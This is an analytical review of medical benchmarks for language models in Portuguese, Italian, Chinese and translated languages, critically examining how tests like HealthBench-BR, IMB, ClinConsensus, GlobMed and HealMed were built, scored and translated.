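Exams cover what a doctor should know in general, while a country's guidelines specify what doctors in its health system should do in a particular case, down to the dose. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) built a test called HealthBench-BR from all 178 clinical guidelines that Brazil's Ministry of Health had online in March 2026. Despite its name, the test isn't a translation of HealthBench, a set of graded health conversations, and it works quite differently.

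GPT-5.2 wrote five pairs of statements from each guideline. One statement in each pair is faithful to the guideline, and the other changes an important detail, such as a dose, how a drug is given or the interval between check-ups. The model under test has to label each of the 1,780 statements true or false. On the half reserved for testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.3%, GPT-5.2 78.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77.6%. These scores are modest, since guessing would give 50%.

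Gemini 3.1 Pro erred mostly by accepting false statements. It answered "true" 63.3% of the time, although only half the statements were true. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it accepted about a third of the false statements and rejected fewer than a tenth of the true ones. A doctor who asked such a model to confirm a misremembered dose could be told that the dose was correct. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, answered "true" even more often (69.6%).

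In another experiment, a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 59.4% on its own and 90.0% when a search program supplied it with relevant passages from the guidelines. The model could evidently process Portuguese well enough to use the passages, so its main problem was a lack of information about the Brazilian rules. This is fairly good news for hospitals, because connecting a model to local guidelines is much easier than training a new one.

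The test also has weaknesses. GPT-5.2 wrote the statements and was then tested on them, which could have raised its score, though it did not come first. Abonizio and colleagues acknowledge that they measured recall of guidelines rather than performance in real clinical encounters. One advantage over old exams is that the ministry dates and maintains its guidelines, so when it revises one, someone can identify which statements need replacing.

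### Clinical text in nine languages

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) moved further from the exam format, with 87 tasks drawn from 59 existing datasets of clinical text. Of these, 68 use hospital records or case reports and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. A model may have to find the symptoms in a note, predict a diagnosis, summarize a record or assign a billing code. Real notes are full of abbreviations and non-standard expressions, which exam writers avoid. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) uses similar material on a smaller scale, with 2,892 Brazilian case reports in Portuguese and English.

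BRIDGE has 35 tasks in English, 16 in Chinese, 14 in Spanish, 5 in Japanese, 4 each in German and Russian, and 3 each in French, Norwegian and Portuguese. It has none in Italian. One of the Russian tasks is a complete translation of an English one, and every model did better on the English original.

The team tested 95 models. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on questions from the US licensing exam, scored 44.2 out of 100 on BRIDGE. The highest score for any model was 55.5, with five worked examples of each task. Wu and colleagues call the difference between exam and clinical scores "sobering", but the two scores measure different things. The exam score is the percentage of correct answers, while the BRIDGE score is an average of different measures, including how closely a summary matches the wording of a reference text. The best models scored about 71 on classifying text and below 10 on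 assigning medical codes when given no examples. These results show that a high exam score doesn't guarantee competence with clinical records, but not that models are half as good at clinical work as at exams.

The mix of tasks also differs between languages, so the Norwegian average, which covers three tasks, isn't comparable with the English one. The team reused the labels from the original datasets without having clinicians recheck them, so any mistakes in those labels remain.

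None of these tests closely resembles the questions that worried people type at home. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues warn that results on their exam questions may not carry over to questions from patients. For French, *MediQAl* mentions only one earlier set of open-ended medical questions, with 114 examples. Brazil has more material. Abonizio and colleagues cite MedPT, a collection of 384,000 exchanges between patients and doctors in Portuguese. But a doctor's quick online reply can't serve as an answer key, so a clinician would have to decide what a good answer to each question should contain before anyone could use such exchanges to judge a model.

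## Medical benchmarks in Italian and in Chinese

Italy and China both examine their doctors in the national language, and both have websites where patients ask doctors questions, so both have the raw material for a native benchmark. However, far more benchmarks exist in Chinese. The InclusionMed inventory lists 69 that include Chinese, while Italian had almost none of any size until 2025, when three research groups released tests made from forum posts, practice exams and translated American and Indian questions.

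### Forum posts and specialty exams in Italian

Romano, Riccio and colleagues (2025) released two datasets in *IMB*. The larger, IMB-QA, contains 782,644 exchanges between patients and doctors, about twice as many as the Portuguese collection MedPT. A program copied the exchanges from two public forums, MedicItalia and Dica33, up to July 2024. The team chose these forums partly because they verify doctors' credentials. The most common subjects are urology, digestive complaints and mental health.

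In one exchange, a user asks whether a psychiatrist needs further training to practise psychotherapy. The answer, which depends on Italian professional rules, is that a psychiatrist can register as a psychotherapist without it, but a psychologist must first complete a specialization course.

The team kept the patients' questions in their original wording but had a language model, Llama3-Med42-8B, rewrite the doctors' answers. The model cut repetition and colloquial phrases and gave all the answers a similar style. A second program, trained to recognize names in Italian text, then marked the names of patients, doctors, cities and hospitals, as well as email addresses and other identifying details. Llama3-Med42-8B replaced these with generic terms.

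To see how well this worked, the team examined 2,163 answers drawn equally from all categories. Personal data appeared in 27% of the original answers, 7% of the rewritten ones and 1% of the final ones, so the rewriting removed more personal data than the step designed for that. The true final figure is probably above 1%, because the team measured it with the same program that had marked the data for removal, and that program would probably miss anything it missed the first time, such as the name of a village. The percentages leave out the patients' questions, which are more likely than the doctors' answers to reveal an age, a job and a rare disease together. Many records also include the address of the original forum page, where anyone can read the unedited exchange. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that complete anonymization is difficult with medical text.

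The second dataset, IMB-MCQA, has 25,862 multiple-choice questions in 60 fields. They come from CompitoInClasse.org, a website where medical graduates practise for entrance exams to specialist training. One question asks which statement about contact dermatitis is correct. Only 49% of the site's users chose the answer marked correct, that cosmetics often cause it. The dataset gives this percentage for each question, more detail about human performance than most benchmarks offer. However, the users were practising, so some may have looked up answers or tried the same question before.

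### How far IMB works as a test

The multiple-choice questions are the easier part to use because a program can score them without any reference text. Romano and colleagues tested ten models and report that those with more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got nearly 85% right. The questions also cover some distinctly Italian medicine, such as thermal medicine (treatment with spa waters), a recognized specialty in Italy.

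The source of the questions is a weakness. Romano and colleagues describe them as past exam questions with expert-validated answers, but they copied both from a practice site rather than from the examining authority. They also concede that some questions have more than one valid interpretation. The site is public, so models may have seen the questions in training. The benchmark's licence forbids distributing altered versions, so a group that found wrong answers could publish a list of them but would need permission to release a corrected benchmark.

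For the forum questions, the team compared each model's answer with the rewritten doctor's answer using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored highest, between 0.63 and 0.65 depending on the subject. When a search program supplied it with five similar answers from a separate pool of 100,000 IMB answers, its scores rose to between 0.67 and 0.71. Training small models on IMB also raised their BERTScores. Llama 3.2 1B went from 0.64 to 0.70, although its score on METEOR, another measure of textual similarity, fell from 0.21 to 0.17.

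Romano and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to the task may matter more than its size. The evidence is weak because the scores measure similarity to reference answers, which is a poor guide to medical quality. For example, "Take this drug with alcohol" and "Never take this drug with alcohol" are similar sentences that give opposite advice. One model also polished all the reference answers, so they share a style that a system can pick up from seeing five of them or training on thousands. The higher scores may therefore reflect better medical content, closer imitation of that style, or both. A few Italian doctors could find out which by grading answers from before and after adaptation, without knowing which were which.

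The rewriting may also have altered the advice. If the model dropped a warning or changed "sometimes" to "usually", the reference answer contains an error that wasn't in the doctor's answer. Romano and colleagues mention manual oversight but don't report how often the medical content changed. Many of the original answers were also poor references, since doctors on a forum often give generic advice or recommend a visit in person.

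The most valuable part of IMB-QA is therefore its questions, in which hundreds of thousands of Italians describe their symptoms in their own words. As with MedPT, clinicians would first have to decide what a good answer to each question should contain.

### An Italian test with little medicine in it

*MedBench-IT* (Lazzaroni, Angioi and colleagues, 2025) contains 17,410 questions in the style of Italy's medical school entrance exam. They come from Edizioni Simone, a publisher of preparation materials. Biology and chemistry make up 51% of the set, and the rest covers logic, general culture, mathematics and physics. One logic question, for example, is about a woman who goes to the seaside in August if and only if she has not been to the mountains in July.

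DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 91.9%. GPT-4o scored 83.9% overall, with 92.4% in biology but 64.9% in logic. GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence of how it would advise an Italian patient, because candidates sit this exam before studying any medicine. The benchmark is a reasonable test of school-level science and reasoning in Italian.

The team also ran GPT-4o twice on the whole set. The model changed its choice on 11% of the questions, and 6.2% went from right to wrong or the reverse. These changes nearly cancelled out in the total, but on a set of 100 questions they could easily move a score by a few points. A smaller model, Aya Expanse 8B, scored 46.7% when it had to answer directly and 0.1% when it had to explain its reasoning first. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so the second score can't be a measure of knowledge. Most likely the scoring program failed to find the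 answers in the model's output.

The questions belong to the publisher and are not public, so models are less likely to have trained on them. However, other researchers need an agreement with the publisher before they can check the answer keys.

### MedQA and MedMCQA in Italian and Spanish

The third group started from English. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) used the model Qwen-2.5-72B to translate MedQA and MedMCQA into Italian and Spanish. They then had the text translated back into English and compared it with the original. The two were very similar, with a BERTScore of 96.6 out of 100. This check catches lost or garbled content, but it can't show whether a question suits Italy, because an American treatment threshold would be the same after both translations. They reserved MedExpQA, a smaller set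 whose Italian version people had checked, for a separate test.

The project's main purpose was to produce reasoning traces, which are written explanations that lead from a question to its answer. The team first gathered medical articles from Wikipedia and kept only topics covered in all three languages. This removed the most articles from English, because the English Wikipedia had about 29,300 medical pages and the Italian one about 8,500. For each question, a search program found the five most relevant passages, and the model Qwen3-32B condensed them. The same model then wrote an explanation using the passages, the question, the options and the correct answer. This produced more than 500,000 traces, about a third of them in Italian.

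Ferrazzi and colleagues discarded the reasoning traces whose final answer did not match the answer key, which were fewer than 5% of the total. This low rate is not evidence of good reasoning, because the model was given the answer in advance. The key is probably wrong for some MedMCQA questions, and for those the method produces arguments for the wrong answer in three languages.

The traces raised scores. Before each test question, the team showed a model two similar solved questions, either with or without their traces. The table gives accuracy on MedQA for four of the models.

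| Model | English, no traces | Italian, no traces | Gap | English, with traces | Italian, with traces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 70.9% | 53.4% | 17.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.8% | 65.3% | 6.5 | 85.5% | 80.0% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5% | 72.3% | 4.2 | 84.3% | 76.4% | 7.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 77.6% | 72.8% | 4.8 | 87.1% | 82.4% | 4.7 |

Across ten models of different sizes, the traces raised MedQA scores by an average of 9.9 points in English and 7.1 in Italian, widening the gap between the languages by 2.8 points. On MedMCQA, the gain was 8.7 points in both languages. Material in Italian clearly helps a model that works in Italian, but providing the same material in every language doesn't necessarily close the gap.

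These questions have matching English versions, which IMB lacks, so results can be compared between languages. Their medical content, however, is still American or Indian.

### The same exam in German, French and Italian

Switzerland offers a way around this trade-off because it examines doctors in three languages. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues used 114 practice questions that the Swiss government provides in German, French and Italian versions prepared by professional medical translators. The website reports whether a submitted answer is right but doesn't publish the answer key, so models are unlikely to have learned it.

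The team ran five models ten times each. Average accuracy ranged from 64% for Llama 3.3 70B to 87% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models did about as well in French as in German but significantly worse in Italian, with an odds ratio of 0.64, so a model that got 80% right in German would get about 72% right in Italian. Claude was the exception. It did best in French and Italian, which shows that a model could avoid the drop in Italian even in early 2025.

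Most models did better when the instructions were in English and only the question was in German, French or Italian. A study that changes the language of both will tend to overstate the difficulty of the questions themselves.

The exam tests Swiss medicine, which may differ from practice at a hospital in Milan. One question describes a two-year-old who has recovered from a three-minute seizure and seems feverish. The official answer is for the family doctor to see him the same day, but Claude chose to send him to an emergency centre. Strasser and colleagues note that the right choice depends on whether same-day appointments are available, and that even Swiss candidates might dispute the official answer. Another question could no longer be answered because Switzerland had changed its vaccination schedule.

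### The Chinese majority of MedQA

MedQA, which many people think of as an English dataset, has included a large Chinese benchmark since its release in 2020. Of its 61,097 questions, 34,251 are in simplified Chinese, from mainland China's licensing exam, and 14,123 are in traditional Chinese, from Taiwan's. The other 12,723, or 21%, are in English.

In a table of scores, "MedQA" nearly always means the English test set. Even the Beijing researchers Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*, describe MedQA as a set of English questions based on American exams, and they call for tests that reflect local practice. Romano and colleagues do list it as bilingual but criticize it for not making clear how the questions are divided between languages, although the original paper gives the number in each.

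The best program in that paper scored 70.1% on the mainland questions, 42.0% on the Taiwanese ones and 36.7% on the American ones. The exams differ, so these scores don't measure a gap between languages. They may help explain why the English part became the standard, since a harder test leaves more room for new models to show improvement. Exams in the same language can also be very different, as the two Chinese scores suggest, so a test written for Taiwan may not suit mainland China.

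### Chinese exams, national rules and traditional medicine

Several larger Chinese benchmarks followed. CMExam, released in 2023, has more than 60,000 questions from mainland China's licensing exam, with explanations of the answers. It also includes labels for disease group, hospital department, discipline, type of skill and difficulty, so users can see where a model fails. GPT-4 scored 61.6% at the time, compared with 71.6% for people.

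Like the Korean doctors' exam, the Chinese one covers national rules. It has 600 questions in four parts, one of which includes Chinese health regulations, ethics and psychology (Tong, Guan and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence in global health equity*). Doctors have to know, for example, which infections Chinese law requires them to report and how quickly.

CMB, also from 2023, is broader. It has about 280,000 multiple-choice questions from exams for doctors, nurses, pharmacists, technicians and medical students, plus 74 complex cases that models discuss in their own words. It includes traditional Chinese medicine, which has its own hospitals and licensed practitioners in China. A question in this field might describe a patient's pulse and tongue coating and ask for the matching pattern of illness or herbal formula. The US licensing exam has no such questions, so a translation of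 it would not test this knowledge. A correct answer shows that the model knows what the examiners teach, not that the treatment works. The knowledge is useful whether or not the treatment works, since a patient in China may well ask about a herbal prescription from a licensed doctor.

MedBench, which is unrelated to MedBench-IT, began as a collection of about 40,000 questions from Chinese medical exams and clinical cases, and grew into an online testing service. Developers submit their models' answers, and the service keeps the answer key private, which makes it harder to train a model on the test. The fourth version also tests models that interpret images and models that act as agents.

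Language models are now approaching the maximum score on Chinese medical exams, much as they did on MedQA in English. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite scores of 95.3% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 Turbo on the 2021 licensing exam and 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 exam. Chinese researchers therefore have the same reason as American ones to look for harder tests.

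### ClinConsensus: 30 criteria for each case

One such test is *ClinConsensus*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), a team at the technology company Alibaba. It has 2,500 open-ended cases in Chinese, covering 36 specialties. About 60% are for professionals and the rest for patients or their families. In all, 141 physicians helped build the cases, inventing them or adapting real ones, and a second physician reviewed each case. Each case has a rubric of 30 criteria that an answer either meets or misses. Some concern specific drugs, doses and test results, and others concern communication, safety and compliance with Chinese regulations.

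The team chose an unusual scoring rule because an average can give high scores to answers that meet the easy criteria but omit the essentials. An answer that meets nine criteria or fewer scores zero. From the tenth onwards, each criterion adds 1/21 of the full mark, so an answer that meets 20 criteria scores 11/21, or 52%. The benchmark score is the average over all cases.

To choose the threshold, the team asked doctors from leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and other doctors graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of 30 criteria. An answer that met ten would score less than 5%. The scale is therefore severe, and a score of 33% does not mean a third of a doctor's ability. It also favours uneven performance. Two answers that meet 10 criteria each average less than 5%, while one that meets 5 and another that meets 15 average 14%.

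Among 11 models, GPT-5.2 came first with 32.9%, and Grok 4.1 Fast came last with 17.8%. Their simple percentages of criteria met were 52.1% and 39.6%, both higher than the doctors' 34%. The models didn't necessarily give better care, because doctors writing for colleagues or patients may leave out what seems obvious, and they get no credit for those points on a checklist. The scores are low partly because the team had removed cases on which earlier models met more than half the criteria.

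Models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of those about the medical content of the case. On the severe scale, they scored 36.5% for extracting facts from documents, 18.3% for finding evidence or following guidelines, and 17.8% for drug interactions and contraindications. On 160 cases, no model reached the threshold. In one of them, a cancer patient probably had lung inflammation caused by immunotherapy, and every model left out the same diagnostic and treatment steps.

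ClinConsensus has no matched English version, so its results cannot be compared directly with results in English. Zheng and colleagues warn that the benchmark would need to be validated again before use in another health system.

### Consumer questions in Chinese and English

The oldest direct comparison of Chinese and English is now mainly of historical interest. In May 2023, Tong and colleagues tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4, on 160 questions from the Chinese medical licensing exam. It answered 81.25% correctly in Chinese and 86.25% in English translation.

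Wu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in May 2025. They took 150 yes/no health questions from an American research competition on misinformation, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. Bilingual experts translated the questions into Chinese and checked the translations by translating them back into English. Eleven models, four American and seven Chinese, answered every question once in each language. The models averaged 93.82% in Chinese and 95.27% in English, a gap of 1.45 points, or about two questions per model.

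The team found no significant effect of language (P = 0.41), meaning that chance alone could easily produce a difference as large as the one tested. Pooling these answers with those from a second round, in which the prompt told models to act as a committee of experts, gives a matching result. Chinese was slightly ahead in the second round, with 91.82% against 91.45%, which partly cancelled out the English lead in the first. The same calculation for the plain questions alone gives a P value of about 0.08. This is still above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but it makes a small English advantage more plausible than the pooled result does. Both calculations are rough, because they treat answers to the same question as independent.

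The study is good evidence against a large gap on simple questions in these two languages, but it can't rule out a small one. A small gap may matter when nearly all answers are right. The models made 102 mistakes in Chinese and 78 in English, so a question asked in Chinese was about 30% more likely to get a wrong answer.

Grok 3 scored 4.7 points higher in English, and DeepSeek R1 scored 2.7 points higher in Chinese, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek's English explanations were significantly harder to understand than its Chinese ones, a problem that accuracy on yes/no questions would not reveal.

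The questions also limit the result. Random guessing would get about half of them right, and because they originated in English, they may not include what people in China most often ask. Six of the models could search the web, and a Chinese question may have led them to different pages than an English one. If so, the study compared Chinese and English websites as well as the models.

Newer models show a similar pattern on a narrower subject. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 36 patient questions about a hip disease. Specialists gave every model a median accuracy of 5 out of 5 in both English and Chinese. Practical usefulness varied more. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol's Chinese answers, for instance, gave patients less advice they could act on than its English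 answers did. Because the medians were at the top of the scale, the accuracy scores could hardly have shown a difference between the languages, but they make a serious loss of accuracy in Chinese unlikely for this disease.

### A Chinese cancer exam in two languages

Zhou and colleagues ran the comparison in the opposite direction, from Chinese into English. They used 562 mock questions for the exam that Chinese radiation oncologists take for promotion to attending physician. A senior specialist translated the questions, a second one checked the translation, and both versions kept the Chinese answer key. The researchers instructed the models in the prompts to follow Chinese practice.

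| Model | Chinese | English | English minus Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max | 86.30% | 83.27% | −3.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.23% | 80.78% | −4.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.56% | 82.21% | −0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 75.09% | 76.16% | +1.07 |

The two Chinese models led in Chinese, and both scored lower in English. DeepSeek's drop of 4.45 points, or 25 questions, was the only significant change (P = 0.013). It becomes borderline (P = 0.052) with the correction for multiple comparisons that the team used elsewhere. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that models always do best in English.

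GPT-5's score hardly changed when the questions were in its strongest language, so poor Chinese can't be the main reason for its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it lacked knowledge of medical practice in China, and they looked for evidence in its explanations. Of its 140 wrong answers in Chinese, 76 came with reasoning clear enough to classify. The team attributed 33 of these to conflicts between international and Chinese guidelines, 16 to the use of foreign statistics and 27 to false facts or faulty logic. In one case, GPT-5 put head and neck tumours at under 5% of all cancers, which is right for the United States, but the Chinese answer key gives 5–10%.

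Some of these classifications are doubtful. For a man with early-stage seminoma, a testicular cancer, GPT-5 recommended 40–45 gray of radiation after surgery, while the answer key has 20–30. The team counted this as a conflict between guidelines, but also noted that the higher dose comes from protocols for high-risk patients or for treatment after a relapse. GPT-5 may therefore have chosen the wrong protocol, which would be a mistake in any country. The other 64 wrong answers remain unexplained, and the team didn't analyse the other models' errors in the same way.

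The study can't establish that Chinese models in general are better at answering questions about Chinese medicine. It tested only two Chinese and two American models, and one of the American ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was built for speed and wasn't Google's strongest. Gemini still scored within four points of Qwen in Chinese and above DeepSeek in English, so most of the difference between the groups comes from GPT-5. On ClinConsensus, which also follows Chinese practice, the newer GPT-5.2 scored higher than every other model, including all the Chinese ones.

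Another possible explanation is that the questions were in the models' training data. They come from publicly available practice material, which a Chinese company's training data may be more likely to include. A model trained on the Chinese originals would do better on them than on a new English translation, as DeepSeek and Qwen did. Zhou and colleagues searched for copies online and found none, but they can't inspect the training data. New questions, written by Chinese oncologists and kept offline until the test, would separate knowledge of medical practice in China from memorization of the exam.

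## Translating English benchmarks into other languages

Translating an English benchmark takes much less work than building a test from a country's own exams. A language model can translate thousands of questions in a day, and the answer key already exists. Translation also produces the same questions in every language, which researchers need in order to measure how much a model's performance differs between languages.

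Translating a benchmark is cheapest when nobody checks the result, and checking is often partial. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a general benchmark in 61 languages, with experts evaluating 30,000 samples in 15 of them. For another benchmark, people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated texts.

### GlobMed: 46,000 items in 20 languages

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe GlobMed, a medical dataset with more than 800,000 entries in 20 languages. They started with 49,147 items from 11 existing datasets, including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and HEAD-QA. The items include multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, and questions about whether one medical statement follows from another.

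The team first read the items and removed 3,222 that were incomplete, badly organized or barely related to medicine. Nearly nine in ten of these came from HEAD-QA and BioNLI, a set based on research abstracts. MedQA lost only 12 of its 11,451 questions. The screening criteria did not include whether the recorded answer was right, so an outdated answer from an old MedMCQA exam could easily pass.

Next, a program picked out the medical terms in each item and looked them up in a dictionary of about 350,000 translation pairs the team had built. The dictionary covers Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. It doesn't cover Yoruba, Zulu or the other lower-resource languages (those with little digital text and labelled data), where a translation program probably needs the most help with terminology.

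A language model then received the original text with any dictionary entries and wrote a first translation. The team chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet after medical experts compared five tools, including Google Translate and DeepL. It later upgraded to Claude 4.0 Sonnet. A second model agent compared the translation with the original and suggested improvements, and a third used the suggestions to write the final version. If the same underlying model does all three steps, it may miss its own mistakes.

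The 45,925 items that passed the screening became over 800,000 entries, so the larger number mostly counts versions of the same questions.

Medical experts rated samples of the translations for accuracy, fluency and completeness on a scale from 1 to 5. Each sample had 300 items in one of six languages, and two experts rated each item. Average accuracy was 4.93 in French, 4.84 in German, 4.77 in Japanese, 4.69 in Korean, 4.41 in Swahili and 3.74 in Yoruba. The Yoruba figure is uncertain because the two experts often disagreed. When Yang and colleagues grouped the ratings into three bands (1–2, 3 and 4–5), the Yoruba experts chose the same band for accuracy only 53% of the time.

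The team reports no ratings for the other languages, including Wolof and Zulu. In the six rated languages, the experts reviewed fewer than 1% of the items. A sample of this size can give a fair estimate of average quality, but errors in the remaining items go uncorrected.

### Starting from Spanish

Some benchmarks are translated from languages other than English. *MedExpQA* (Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri, 2024) uses 622 clinical cases from the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. Spain's health ministry publishes the exam and its answers each year, and volunteer doctors write explanations of why each option is right or wrong. According to *CasiMedicos-Arg* (2024), the researchers who prepared the cases translated them automatically into English, French and Italian, then revised the translations by hand. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question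 Answering* (2026) added Basque and Kazakh versions of the 125 test questions, and native speakers revised every translation.

Alonso and colleagues tested four small models, now well out of date, on a Spanish exam and its English translation. Before any training on the exam, each model scored 7 to 11 points higher in English, averaged over six test conditions. Translation errors can't explain the lower Spanish scores, because the Spanish text was the original. The models did worse in Spanish because they had learned mostly from English.

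After training on the exam cases, a model called BioMistral answered 58.4% of the Spanish questions correctly on its own. Its score rose to 82.4% when it also received the doctors' explanations, with the phrases that gave away the answer removed. As with the Brazilian guidelines, the model could evidently process the language well enough to use the missing information when given it.

### HealMed: doctors check every translation

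*HealMed* (2026) tests most directly how translation affects medical scores, because it compares the same models on machine translations and on corrected versions of them. It has 1,000 items: 300 multiple-choice questions, 400 open-ended questions and 300 pairs of statements for which the model decides whether the first supports the second. Each item is available in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.5 produced the Thai translations, and the rest came from GlobMed.

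The project took two years and involved 23 physicians and other medical experts. Each of the 8,000 translated items had two reviewers. The first compared the translation with the English, rated it and corrected it where necessary. The second rated the machine translation independently, checked the first reviewer's changes and fixed any remaining errors. All the reviewers were fluent in English and the language they reviewed. However, none lists an institution in Africa or in a German-speaking country, so some may have known local clinical usage less well than the Thai reviewers, who work at a hospital in Thailand.

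For 150 of the items, the English text that the reviewers treated as the source was itself a translation of questions from Spanish exams.

To measure the effect of the corrections, the *HealMed* team calculated an English-adjusted shift:

shift = (reviewed score − machine-translated score in the language) − (the same difference in English)

The English items needed no translation, so a difference between the two English scores should mostly come from models answering slightly differently on a second run. Subtracting that difference removes changes unrelated to translation.

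In an invented example, a model scores 70% on the machine-translated Thai questions and 76% on the reviewed ones, a difference of 6 points. Its two English scores are 90% and 91%, a difference of 1 point, so its shift is 6 − 1 = +5 points. A second model has a shift of −4 points. The average of the two shifts is only +0.5 points, which would suggest that the corrections hardly mattered, but the mean absolute shift, calculated without the signs, is 4.5 points.

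Across 14 models and the six sets of multiple-choice questions and statement pairs, the mean absolute change in scores after the corrections was 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. It was smaller in the other five languages. Scores rose in some combinations of language and question set and fell in others.

| Language | Experts' accuracy rating of the machine translation | Words changed in review | Mean absolute shift (points) |
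|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.87 | 12.1% | under 3.8 |
| Spanish | 4.92 | 1.0% | under 3.8 |
| Portuguese | 4.74 | 2.7% | under 3.8 |
| Japanese | 4.70 | 5.7% | under 3.8 |
| Chinese | 4.73 | 5.2% | under 3.8 |
| Thai | 4.71 | 9.1% | 4.9 |
| Swahili | 4.50 | 1.8% | 3.8 |
| Zulu | 4.60 | 1.1% | 5.8 |

The German percentage includes corrections to formatting and character encoding.

A shift of about five points for one model on one set of questions is nearly as large as the average 5.9-point gap between English and Thai. Translation quality could therefore change the conclusion about Thai, but it is very unlikely to change the conclusion about Zulu, where models scored an average of 28.9 points lower than in English even on the corrected items.

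### High ratings and changed scores

Before correcting the machine translations, the experts rated them highly, with averages across all eight languages of 4.72 for accuracy, 4.71 for fluency and 4.88 for completeness. GlobMed's own experts gave similar ratings in the languages that both projects rated. Correcting the translations could still move scores by several points, which may seem odd given these high ratings.

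Part of the explanation is that an average doesn't show how bad the worst items are. If 72 of 100 translations earn a 5 and 28 earn a 4, the average is 4.72, the same as if 93 earn a 5 and seven earn a 1. The corrections might not change any answers in the first case, but could change seven in the second.

The position of an error matters too. A reviewer rates the whole item, which may include a long case history, and can reasonably give a 4 if one term is imprecise but the text is easy to understand. But if that term distinguishes two answer options, correcting it can change the model's choice.

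Some of the shift is probably chance. Reviewers changed about the same share of words in Zulu as in Spanish, yet the shift in Zulu was the largest. A model that is partly guessing in Zulu will often change its answers between runs, even if the text stays the same. Each model answered each item only once, and with 75 questions in each multiple-choice set, one changed answer moved the score by 1.3 points.

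In two runs of GPT-4o on the Italian entrance-exam test, 6.2% of its answers switched between right and wrong. If the models in *HealMed* varied as much, chance alone would produce a mean absolute shift of roughly two to three points, so the published shifts of 3.8 to 5.8 points probably overstate the effect of the corrections.

Shifts that remain after averaging over all 14 models are less likely to be due to chance, since random changes in different models tend to cancel out. On the statement pairs based on hospital notes, the models scored an average of 3.4 points higher on the reviewed Chinese items and 3.3 points higher on the reviewed Swahili ones, after adjusting for English. The largest shift in Thai was 6.9 points, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The corrections seem to have had a real effect on some question sets. Running every model several times on both versions,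 as Yang and colleagues did with their translated questions, would give a better estimate of the size of that effect.

### Where translations go wrong

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how translation errors affected scores on general tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic that the program DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. After accounting for whether a model could answer the English original, they found that models were about 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly if its translation contained an error. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in 63% of cases, which implies that errors lowered overall accuracy by about 4.3 points.

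The translation errors hardly affected the ranking of the eight models, because all the models' scores fell by about the same amount. A hospital could therefore trust a translated test more for comparing models than for deciding whether the best one is good enough. However, the evidence is correlational, and GPT-5.2's error markings agreed only moderately with those of professional translators.

The most obvious errors concern terminology. *HealMed*'s instructions to reviewers give the example of translating "bachelor's degree" as "single man's degree". Medical mistakes can be harder to notice. Nephritic and nephrotic syndrome are two different patterns of kidney disease, and a translator who confuses them produces a sentence that still sounds medically plausible. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA* (2026) reports that the first machine translations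 of a test with medical images sometimes translated medical terms imprecisely. The team had GPT-5.4 revise the terminology before experts reviewed the questions.

The right term also depends on how doctors speak. In *HealMed*, a Japanese clinician reported generally preferring Japanese terms but keeping English abbreviations for common tests, such as CT and MRI. A Thai clinician kept many more English terms because they have no authoritative Thai version. Changing a Thai word back into English may therefore make a question more natural for a Thai doctor, but it may also make the question easier for a model that learned the term from English text. A higher score after review doesn't necessarily mean the machine translation was wrong.

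Negation matters most in questions that ask for the false statement. One MedExpQA question describes a man with raised spots on his shins and blood in his urine, and asks which statement about the likely kidney disease is false. The correct choice is the statement that heavy, nephrotic-range protein loss is frequent. If a translator leaves out the word "false", the other four options become correct answers, but the answer key still lists the false one, so a knowledgeable model would lose the point.

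Errors in numbers and units can make a question unanswerable. Thellmann and colleagues found an arithmetic problem whose Slovenian version changed feet to metres without converting the figures. In a medical question, the same mistake could turn a safe dose into a dangerous one. To guard against this, GlobMed's prompts instruct the models to copy every number and unit exactly and keep the original decimal separator. But German uses a comma for decimals and a full stop to separate thousands, so a German reader could read a dose of "1.125 mg" as 1,125 mg.

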